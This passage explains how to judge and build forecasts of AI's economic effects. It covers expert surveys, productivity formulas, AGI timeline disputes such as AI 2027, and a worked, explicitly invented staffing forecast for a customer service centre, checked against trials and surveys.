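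The planner could use a trial on her own calls, records from centres that already use the software, and the vendor's tests. The trial might be too short, the other centres might have easier customers, and the vendor might have chosen favourable examples. Because these weaknesses differ, she would have good reason to take the figure seriously if all three sources suggested that software could take over about 30% of the work. All three could still be wrong if a future law gave callers the right to speak to a person.

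### Checks for any ensemble

A reader can run most of these checks with a spreadsheet and the forecasters' own notes.

1. **What varied?** Write down what changed between the members and what stayed fixed. If every run assumes exponential growth, add at least one forecast in which growth slows.
2. **How many families are there?** Group members that share data, code, a vendor or an author, and give each group one vote. If the average changes a lot, it depended on who happened to take part.
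3. **Does the average describe anyone?** Plot the members one by one. In Cal-Adapt's projections for California at the end of the century, most models cluster between 3 and 5 °C of warming and a few reach 7 or 8 °C. Their average of about 4.7 °C conceals the hot group.
4. **How uncertain is each member?** Ask for ranges as well as central forecasts, and combine them with the law of total variance. Keep different decisions and policies in separate forecasts.
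5. **How often did earlier outcomes fall outside the range?** If reality behaved like one more member, it would fall outside the range of *n* forecasts with probability 2/(n + 1). That is half the time for three forecasters and a fifth of the time for nine. If it has happened much more often over many separate forecasts, the ensemble is too narrow.
6. **What could make every member wrong in the same direction?** Name the possible cause, estimate its effect separately and widen the range to allow for it. The planner could ask each of her three consultants where the share of calls that software can handle came from. If all of them name the vendor, she should work out how many agents she would need if the vendor's figure were half as large.

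## Where AI forecasters disagree, and why

Two forecasts can differ because the forecasters expect different AI systems, because they expect the same systems but disagree about the effect on the economy, or because they answered different questions. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these is the cause. New benchmark results could settle a dispute about how good AI will become, but not one about how many people companies will employ. If the forecasters only defined their terms differently, careful reading may be enough to resolve the dispute.

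### A survey with three futures

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average.

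Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI in 2030:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all of those that take five days | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people; outperforms all customer service agents | 14.0% |

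An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. But the scenarios did not specify whether companies would use the AI, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation or technical problems could delay adoption.

Respondents then forecast each economic quantity without assuming any particular scenario, and again assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives the median forecasts in percent, with those for the rapid scenario in brackets. Growth is the average yearly growth of gross domestic product (GDP) over five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in early 2025.

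| Group | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (3.3) | 2.5 (3.5) | 61.0 (59.1) | 58.3 (55.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 (3.7) | 3.0 (5.3) | 61.1 (60.0) | 60.0 (54.0) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (3.7) | 2.5 (4.0) | 62.0 (59.0) | 58.2 (54.6) |
| General public | 2.4 (3.5) | 2.8 (4.5) | 62.0 (60.6) | 60.0 (57.7) |

The economists thought there was a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet expected growth only slightly above its recent rate of 2.4%. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

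Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. The economists forecast labor force participation of 55.0% in 2050 under the rapid scenario and 59.2% under the slow one. That 4.2-point difference among about 270 million adults is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. Their estimate assumes that AI has no effect on jobs in the slow scenario, and the two scenarios could differ in other ways too.

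Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and the researchers later excluded some of those. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, but this changed the results little. They also suspect that the historical charts in the survey pulled forecasts towards past values.

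### What the medians hide

The four groups' median forecasts of participation in 2030 lie within one percentage point of each other, but the economists were much less certain than this closeness suggests. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for a low, a middle and a high value, with a 10% chance of a result below the low value and a 10% chance of one above the high value. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and mixed the curves, which is like picking an economist at random and drawing a value from that person's curve.

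The economists' mixed curve for labor force participation has a median of 61.0% and an 80% range of 56.9% to 65.2%, a difference of about 22 million people between the two ends. In the rapid scenario, the range for 2030 is wider, from 53.1% to 64.4%. By 2050 it runs from below 45% to 64.7%, which includes both a slight rise in participation and a fall unprecedented in modern US history.

A mixed curve shows the full variety of opinion on a panel, but its ranges tend to be too wide if every member is well calibrated.

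### Splitting the variance

To find out what the economists disagreed about, Karger and colleagues applied the law of total variance twice, first to the scenarios and then to the forecasters:

1. They fitted one curve to each economist's overall forecast and another to the same person's forecast for the rapid scenario.
2. They worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% in that scenario, must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3)/0.86 = 2.4% otherwise.
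3. They mixed the curves of all the economists and divided the total variance into a part within the scenarios and a part between them. For growth in 2030, these were 94.9% and 5.1%.
4. They divided each part again, into the uncertainty that individual economists had stated and the disagreement between economists.

Between 11% and 21% of the economists' sets of answers implied a negative variance in step 2, which is impossible, so the researchers left them out. The rest gave these results:

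| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

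The total standard deviation for growth in 2030 is 1.49 percentage points. Disagreement about AI's effects alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.60 points (1.49 × √0.161), and disagreement about the pace of progress only 0.08. So the economists disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. But most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty and would have remained even if they had all agreed.

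The split understates disagreement about pace because step 2 combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The economists disagreed a lot about which of those two was more likely, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably small. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one, and the relative weight they gave to the slow one varied by perhaps 35 percentage points. That produces a standard deviation of 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 points, which accounts for about 2% of the total variance, still far below 16%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may have imagined different systems when they read the same scenario.

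A more important limit is that disagreement about the pace of AI progress widens the spread of growth forecasts only if forecasters expect pace to affect growth. Its contribution to the standard deviation is roughly the spread of the probabilities they give the rapid scenario, multiplied by that scenario's effect on growth. For the economists, that is about 0.1 × 0.9 percentage points, or 0.09 points, close to the published result. If they had expected rapid progress to add 10 points to growth, the same spread of probabilities would have contributed 1 point.

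This may explain why the economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that forecasters disagree about AI and not about economics. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) describes his chart comparing published forecasts by "AI Insiders" and economists. Some insiders expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues say their own sample may not include the most extreme views. The essay offers another explanation, that the two camps start with different beliefs and stay far apart even when paid to find common ground.

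In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts. This is limited evidence that views about the economy depend only weakly on views about the pace of AI.

### Which occupations will grow

Karger and colleagues also divided all work into 43 occupational groups. They asked each respondent to rank ten of these groups by how much employment would change between 2025 and 2030, and to say which would grow. Most economists expected personal care and health jobs to grow, and clerical work, machine operation and assembly jobs to decline.

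The rapid scenario barely changed these rankings, even though AI outperforms every clerical worker in that scenario. The economists' answers were also unrelated to Eloundou's index of exposure to AI. Exposure could still affect jobs, because employment in an occupation also depends on demand and the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Each of the 69 economists judged ten groups, so only about 16 people judged any one group. If half of those 16 expected growth, that share would have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

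### One formula, a tenfold difference

Economists can disagree widely even when they use the same equation. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method relies on a theorem that if a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by about the task's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving. Written out in full, the formula is

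**productivity gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of that worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs**

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same approach with their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs with those of three scenarios that Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, and his colleagues published in 2026:

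| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

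Korinek's definitions differ slightly, and he measures savings in logarithms, so a value of 0.30 means costs fall by 26% and 0.80 means they fall by 55%.

Over ten years, Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66%, while Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%. The inputs differ by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about ten because Aghion and Bunel chose the higher value every time. The first input, the share of GDP exposed to AI, accounts for nearly half of the gap in proportional terms, so it is the one most worth checking.

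Later researchers have revised that input. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. With his other inputs unchanged, that would roughly double the ten-year gain to about 1.3%. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu wrote that his estimates would change considerably only if AI affected more tasks within ten years or became better at making new discoveries. His formula has no term for discoveries, so it can't represent the breakthroughs that the most optimistic respondents in Karger's survey expected.

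Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In both, AI affects roughly 18 to 20% of wages, but the results differ by a factor of about 16. Adhikari attributes the gap to the assumed speed-up, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in experiments and 9 to 12 times in the usage data.

The usage figures are probably too high for the average exposed task, because people are likely to bring AI the tasks where it helps most. Also, making work ten times as fast saves only about three times as much time as making it 1.4 times as fast (90% compared with 29%).

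Korinek's scenarios also show how much forecasts depend on their assumptions. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030 in the extreme scenario, and unemployment reaches nearly 12%. The economists in Karger's survey expected 6% unemployment in 2030 in the survey's rapid scenario. Korinek assumes that companies have already handed the work to AI, while Karger's scenario assumes only that they could, so the two forecasts don't necessarily disagree about economics.

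### Bottlenecks and the speed of adoption

Economists and AI researchers also disagree about bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that economists expect modest growth largely because they think the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. It cites a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become noticeable after 2100.

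A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how strong this effect can be. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

If *s* is 80%, a tenfold speed-up of the AI's part makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast. A thousandfold speed-up makes it just under 5 times as fast, because the remaining fifth still takes as long as before. Better AI can raise the limit only by taking over some of that fifth. Optimists expect this to happen, so both sides can accept the formula but disagree about how *s* will change.

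Verschuere and Cameron, who work for the trading adviser Liminal Capital, build on the same law in a July 2026 article for ProMarket. They give two reasons why economists' forecasts are so far apart. The first is that economists estimate growth, jobs and prices in separate models, so nobody has to reconcile the results. The second is that economists concentrate on what AI can do now and neglect how much of each job it can eventually take over and how fast it will spread.

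Their own model includes four speeds: how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, firms give workers the tools, firms reorganise work around those tools, and AI replaces people. They think firms have been much faster to hand out the tools than to reorganise work, and that AI has barely begun to replace people. The model predicts that AI will add about $2 trillion to US output in the long run and eliminate about 20 million jobs.

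Making the forecasts consistent improves them, because a forecaster who predicts large productivity gains but no change in employment, wages or prices ought to explain where the gains go. But if the model overestimates how much of each job AI can take over, its figures for output, jobs and prices will all be too high. Verschuere and Cameron also say that the limit for each industry doesn't rise as AI improves, which optimists dispute. They disclose that they and their firm could profit if AI-related assets rise in value.

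They put the limit for customer service at 75%, so people at the support centre would still do at least a quarter of the present work, or about 50 agents' worth. The consultant's forecast of 140 agents is well within that limit, but the limit doesn't help the planner decide whether the change will come by 2027.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the spread in forecasts to three disagreements that evidence could settle: whether AI will master tasks with no clear measure of success, whether laws and institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. The article suggests watching wages in different occupations, the spread of AI in regulated industries such as health care, and whether research output begins to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. These measures are more useful than another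 growth forecast because they could show which assumption is wrong. Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates have called for urgent work to understand AI's effects.

### When general AI will arrive

Forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work are almost a century apart, but they concern different events:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
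|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, AI 2027 (2025) | AI automates AI research and far surpasses people | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes harder tests, including one of robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
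| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |

Definitions affect forecasts most clearly on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its two questions attract similar numbers of forecasters and use the same method, but their forecast dates are four years apart because the second question has stricter criteria. Wording also explains part of the gap between the two dates in the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers.

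The AI 2027 date comes from a story that follows one possible path, so it isn't the same kind of median as the others. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, gives dates that assume general AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combined with the experts' median date of 2050, this implies a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, so their median without the assumption would be later. Their forecast is also more cautious than its date suggests because it considers only non-physical work, while the AI Impacts question covered every task.

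Different definitions and conditions don't fully explain why forecasts disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters can still use different inputs or different forms of model.

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 12-hour time horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and wants to know when AI will manage tasks of about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. That takes seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI will reach that level in 28 months. If she changes only the doubling time, using the average of 196 days since 2019, it will take 45 months.

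Now suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total for *n* doublings is

**4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months**

Seven doublings then take only 21 months. This difference comes from the form of the model, and it has a much greater effect on longer tasks. As the number of doublings grows, their total time approaches 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, which never happens with ordinary exponential growth.

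### The dispute over AI 2027's timeline model

One of the models behind AI 2027 gave substantial weight to this faster-than-exponential curve. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve had little support in theory or data, and that another curve the AI Futures Project had used to present its forecast didn't match the model.

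It also pointed out that the starting time horizon hardly affected the result. In the formula above, the date when the faster curve becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction. If today's systems could manage only 43-second tasks instead of 12-hour ones, a thousandfold difference, ordinary exponential growth would take 40 months longer to reach any given task length, but the faster curve would still become infinite after 40 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

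Eli Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that people who can plan and correct their own mistakes don't need new skills each time a project doubles in length. An AI system that acquires these general abilities should therefore move from month-long to year-long tasks more easily than from minute-long to hour-long ones. He also argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that an imperfect model is better than an unstated guess.

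The objection about the starting point is mathematically sound for this curve. Lifland's argument gives a reason to expect some acceleration, but doesn't show that it should be 10% per doubling. Measurements can't yet show which curve is right, because the two are only about five weeks apart after three doublings, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers nearly four doublings. The good match between the model and later time horizons therefore provides little evidence about whether the curve will bend upwards.

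In December 2025, the project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then.

### How independent the methods are

Sarma and colleagues point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent and conclude that the shared shift strengthens the evidence, though they add that all of them have significant limitations.

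Surveys and computed models are open to different errors, such as badly worded questions in a survey or the wrong equation in a model. If the shift had appeared only in surveys, it might have been an effect of who answered. Because it appeared in both, an error specific to one method is a less likely explanation.

But the methods share much of their evidence. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and forecasters on Metaculus and people who build models had seen them too. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons as an input, and anyone answering a survey or a Metaculus question can look at them as well. If METR's tasks make AI look more useful than it is, the error can affect all three methods.

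ChatGPT was a real advance, and forecasters were right to respond to it. But when three methods respond to it, a reader should count it as evidence only once. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In the same pair of surveys, the forecast date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, although the respondents had seen the same year of AI progress.

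The claim is also only about the direction of the shift. The methods still give different dates, 2032 for Metaculus and 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Past revisions towards earlier dates don't mean that the next one will go the same way, since a forecaster who expected that should already have changed her date. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast to a later date.

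Evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks would better test whether the methods are right. For example, METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers measured working time directly and contradicted the experts' forecasts. Surveys, prediction markets and time-horizon models can't easily reveal such errors, because none of them measures what happens in the workplace.

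## Making a forecast for one workplace, step by step

The planner won't find the number she needs in a benchmark trend or a national survey, but both can help her work it out. Climate scientists call this downscaling: they combine a global projection with local facts, such as the height of the surrounding hills, to get a projection for one valley. The planner starts from what AI systems can do and adds facts about her own centre. That centre is invented, and so are all the figures in its forecast, but the evidence she checks them against is real. The procedure is:

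1. Name an outcome that someone can measure, and a date.
2. Split the path from the software's capability to that outcome into steps.
3. For each step, find the nearest case that someone has measured.
4. Give each step a central estimate and a range.
5. Combine the steps.
6. Find the step that contributes most to the uncertainty.
7. Decide what to watch and what to do if it changes.

### The outcome and the steps towards it

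The consultant's forecast of 140 agents by the end of 2027 depends on how much time the software saves and what the company does with that time. The planner first forecasts only the share of agents' working time that the software will save in December 2027, compared with the time the same calls, chats and emails would have taken without it. She can then turn that share into a headcount.

The software saves time on a contact only if it attempts the contact, resolves it, and is in use in the team that would otherwise have handled it. Even then, an agent may have to check the result or send a follow-up. So

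**staff time saved = share attempted × share of those resolved × share of teams using it × time saved per resolved contact**

| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts the software attempts | 60% | 40–80% |
| Attempted contacts it resolves | 70% | 50–85% |
| Teams using it by December 2027 | 50% | 20–80% |
| Staff time saved per resolved contact | 80% | 60–95% |

She sets each range so that she sees a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above it. Multiplying her central estimates gives 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.168, or 17% of staff time. In a centre of 200 agents, that is the work of 34 people.

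The formula assumes that all contacts take equally long. If the contacts the software resolves are half as long as the average, the saving falls to 8%. She should therefore count minutes instead of contacts if the phone system records how long each contact takes.

### Finding the nearest measured cases

The best evidence on how many contacts software attempts and resolves comes from a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The trial, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covered 647 customer service workers and about 681,000 chats in August 2024. Just under half of the workers supervised an AI system that answered some of their chats, and took over if it failed. The others handled every chat themselves.

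Alibaba let the system try only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Of the chats it handled, it finished 35.0% without a worker stepping in. Both figures are far below the planner's ranges, so she needs a good reason to expect more. Her software is more than two years newer, and a company can let it attempt more kinds of contact. But if it resolved only 35% of the contacts it attempted, her central forecast would fall from 17% to 8%.

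Vendors report much higher rates. Lorikeet, which sells AI for customer service, lists a vendor-reported average of 76% for a system called Fin. These figures are hard to compare with the trial because vendors choose what counts as resolved. At Alibaba, customers came back about the same problem within seven days after 43% of all chats, and a vendor might count many of those chats as successes. The planner should write her own definition into the forecast, for example that no human agent took part and the customer didn't return within a week.

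Published adoption figures mostly count firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, since larger firms use AI more. These figures don't help the planner much, because her company has already decided to buy the software and she wants to know how many of its ten teams will be using it.

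The same survey does show how well firms predict their own adoption. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that businesses' six-month forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but that accuracy varied greatly between industries. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, describes a learning curve in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations.

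TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% later said they did. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the survey question covered AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and has since covered AI used in any business function, so a plot of the whole series needs to allow for the change.

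Cases from inside companies are more useful, though adoption varies widely between them. Alibaba gave its system to all its customer service workers the day after the trial ended. At a software company that put no limit on its programmers' use of AI tools, about a fifth of them never used the main ones in the 28 months that researchers studied. Adoption can therefore depend almost entirely on what managers decide or on what staff choose. The planner's managers haven't yet said which it will be, so her range runs from two teams to eight.

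She has no good measurement of the time saved per resolved contact. Alibaba's chats were 64.6% shorter from start to end when the system finished them alone, but the workers handled about three chats at once, so the figure doesn't measure how many minutes of their attention each one took. She should therefore label her range of 60% to 95% as a judgement.

### When extra output gets stuck

Companies can gain a lot at one stage of their work and much less at the end of it. For example, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers with unlimited AI tools at a company that set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025.

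The researchers attribute only part of this to the developers' own use of AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers regard the company's results as an upper bound because few employers are as generous with AI tools or as enthusiastic about them.

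The announcement itself changed little. Output rose as individual developers started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. If the planner's teams start in March 2027 and also need ten months, they will reach the full benefit after her December deadline. Within the company, the gain was about 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A centre with an old customer database may also gain less.

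The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Merged changes were no more likely to be reversed later, which is reassuring, although reversals are a crude measure of quality.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the same kind of gain from writing code to customers' use of the finished apps. They compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps did not.

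Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that human work, such as review, is a poor substitute for the work AI speeds up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If AI's output *a* and human effort *h* count equally, and both start at 1, that elasticity gives

**final output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Doubling *a* while *h* stays the same raises final output by 21%, and even making *a* infinite raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the comparison between developers wasn't randomised, but the result shows why a forecaster shouldn't assume that a percentage gain at one stage will be the same at the next.

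When the software fails to resolve a contact, an agent takes over, and the planner's formula leaves out the extra time this can take. At Alibaba, chats that were too hard for the system took 19.1% longer than comparable human-only chats, and chats in which the customer had become frustrated took 40.8% longer. In a team that uses the software, it fails on 60% × 30% = 18% of contacts. If each of those took an agent 20% longer and half the teams used the software, the centre would lose 1.8% of its staff time, and the central forecast would fall from 17% to 15%.

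### Combining the ranges

The simplest way to combine the ranges is to multiply all the low values and then all the high ones:

- 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 2.4%
- 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 52%

The high result is 21 times the low one. This range is much too wide if the steps are independent, because reaching either end would take four unlikely results in the same direction. If each step has a 10% chance of coming in at or below its low value, the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000.

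A better method uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For independent quantities, variances add, so the planner can add the squares of the ranges:

1. Divide each high value by its low value and take the natural logarithm. For adoption, this is ln(80/20) = 1.39.
2. Square the four results and add them. They are 0.48, 0.28, 1.92 and 0.21, which make 2.90.
3. Take the square root, which is 1.70.
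4. Undo the logarithm: e^1.70 is about 5.5.

The high end of the combined range is therefore about 5.5 times the low end. To place the range around 17%, she can repeat the sum separately for the distances below and above the central estimates. This gives roughly 6% to 31% of staff time, or the work of 11 to 62 agents.

The consultant's forecast of 140 agents would require a saving of 30%, which is possible but close to the top of her range. If her ranges follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance of saving at least that much is about 11%.

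Adoption contributes 1.92 of the 2.90, or two-thirds of the variance, so it is the step most worth investigating. If she narrows the range for resolved contacts from 50–85% to 62–78%, the combined range shrinks only from 5.5-fold to 5.1-fold. If her managers instead commit to a timetable that narrows adoption to 40–60%, the combined range shrinks to 2.9-fold. Talking to the operations director may therefore narrow her forecast more than months of testing would.

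However, this sum only shows which range is widest, and a narrow range can still miss the true value. Alibaba's 35% suggests that her estimate for resolved contacts may be too high. Extending that range down to 35% widens the combined range only to 6.3-fold, but the forecast would halve if the true figure turned out to be 35%.

### When the steps depend on each other

The 5.5-fold range holds only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful here. Good software will probably attempt more contacts and resolve more of them, and team leaders will be keener to use it. The range widens to 12-fold if every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.5, and returns to 21-fold if the correlation is perfect.

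Some steps could also move in opposite directions. Software that attempts more contacts will get harder ones, so it may resolve a smaller share of them. A correlation of −0.5 between those two steps alone narrows the range slightly, to 4.9-fold. The planner can't measure these correlations before the rollout, so she should calculate the range with a few plausible values and check whether her decision changes.

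The Alibaba trial shows that a chain can miss effects altogether. In the trial, 5.8% of chats were eligible, the system finished 35.0% of those, and the chats it finished were 64.6% shorter. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted 1.3% reduction in average chat length, but the measured reduction was 3.2%. Part of the difference came from the 94% of chats that the AI never touched, which were 1.8% shorter. Wang and colleagues found that workers with the system switched away from these chats less often, presumably because they had fewer others to deal with.

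### Checking the result against other companies

The planner has built her forecast from the details of her own workplace. She should also compare it with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar cases. Surveys provide several base rates, and all of them suggest caution about large cuts.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents the consultancy McKinsey's latest survey of about 1,700 people in companies around the world. Only 37% of respondents said AI had raised their company's operating profit at all, nearly the same share as a year earlier. Yet the share of large companies using AI agents widely had grown from 27% to 40%, and 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive.

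The survey also lets us check forecasts of job cuts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce over the next year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year. If the same proportion of these forecasts came true, about 17% would report one. But one year of data is weak evidence, and respondents may not know exactly why their company's workforce shrank.

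Customer service looks similar. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that over 80% of organisations expected to reduce their number of agents, but only a fifth of the service leaders whom Gartner (2025) surveyed had done so because of AI. Some of the organisations that expected cuts may still make them.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the executives surveyed expect AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over three years. For 200 agents, that is only one or two people. But the planner can't apply this average directly to her centre, because it could mean that every firm cuts a little or that 7% of firms cut a tenth of their staff and the rest cut nobody.

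A base rate is a starting point that local evidence can shift. Suppose the planner begins with a 20% chance that her centre will cut agents because of AI, or odds of 1 to 4. Her centre then runs a successful trial, and she thinks such a success is three times as likely at centres that go on to cut agents as at those that don't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The factor of three is her own guess, but writing it down lets a colleague dispute it.

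### Running a pilot

A pilot at the centre can give the planner evidence from her own customers to replace the evidence from China. For six weeks, she could have the phone and chat system send a random half of suitable contacts to the software and the rest to agents. If team leaders chose instead, they might send the software the easy contacts.

If the software resolves 280 of 400 contacts, the rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way, which accounts only for chance variation. Her range for December 2027 should be wider, because the six-week pilot might miss the Christmas returns and the supplier might give it more attention than ordinary customers get.

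She should measure how long agents take rather than ask them how much time they saved, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. She should also count the extra minutes agents spend on contacts the software failed to resolve, and record how many customers come back within a week.

The choice of agents for a trial matters too. In another trial at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution for human agents to use or ignore. On average, chats became faster and ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. The weakest agents gained most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and more of their customers came back. A centre would therefore underestimate such a tool if it tried it only with its best agents, and expect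 too much if it tried it only with new recruits.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Much of the uncertainty about adoption comes from what the planner's own managers will do. She can remove that part by making a separate forecast for each decision they might make, much as Karger and colleagues did with their scenarios for the economy. If all ten teams really use the software, the central forecast is a saving of 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 34% of staff time, with a range of about 18% to 49%. If the managers cancel the project, the saving is zero.

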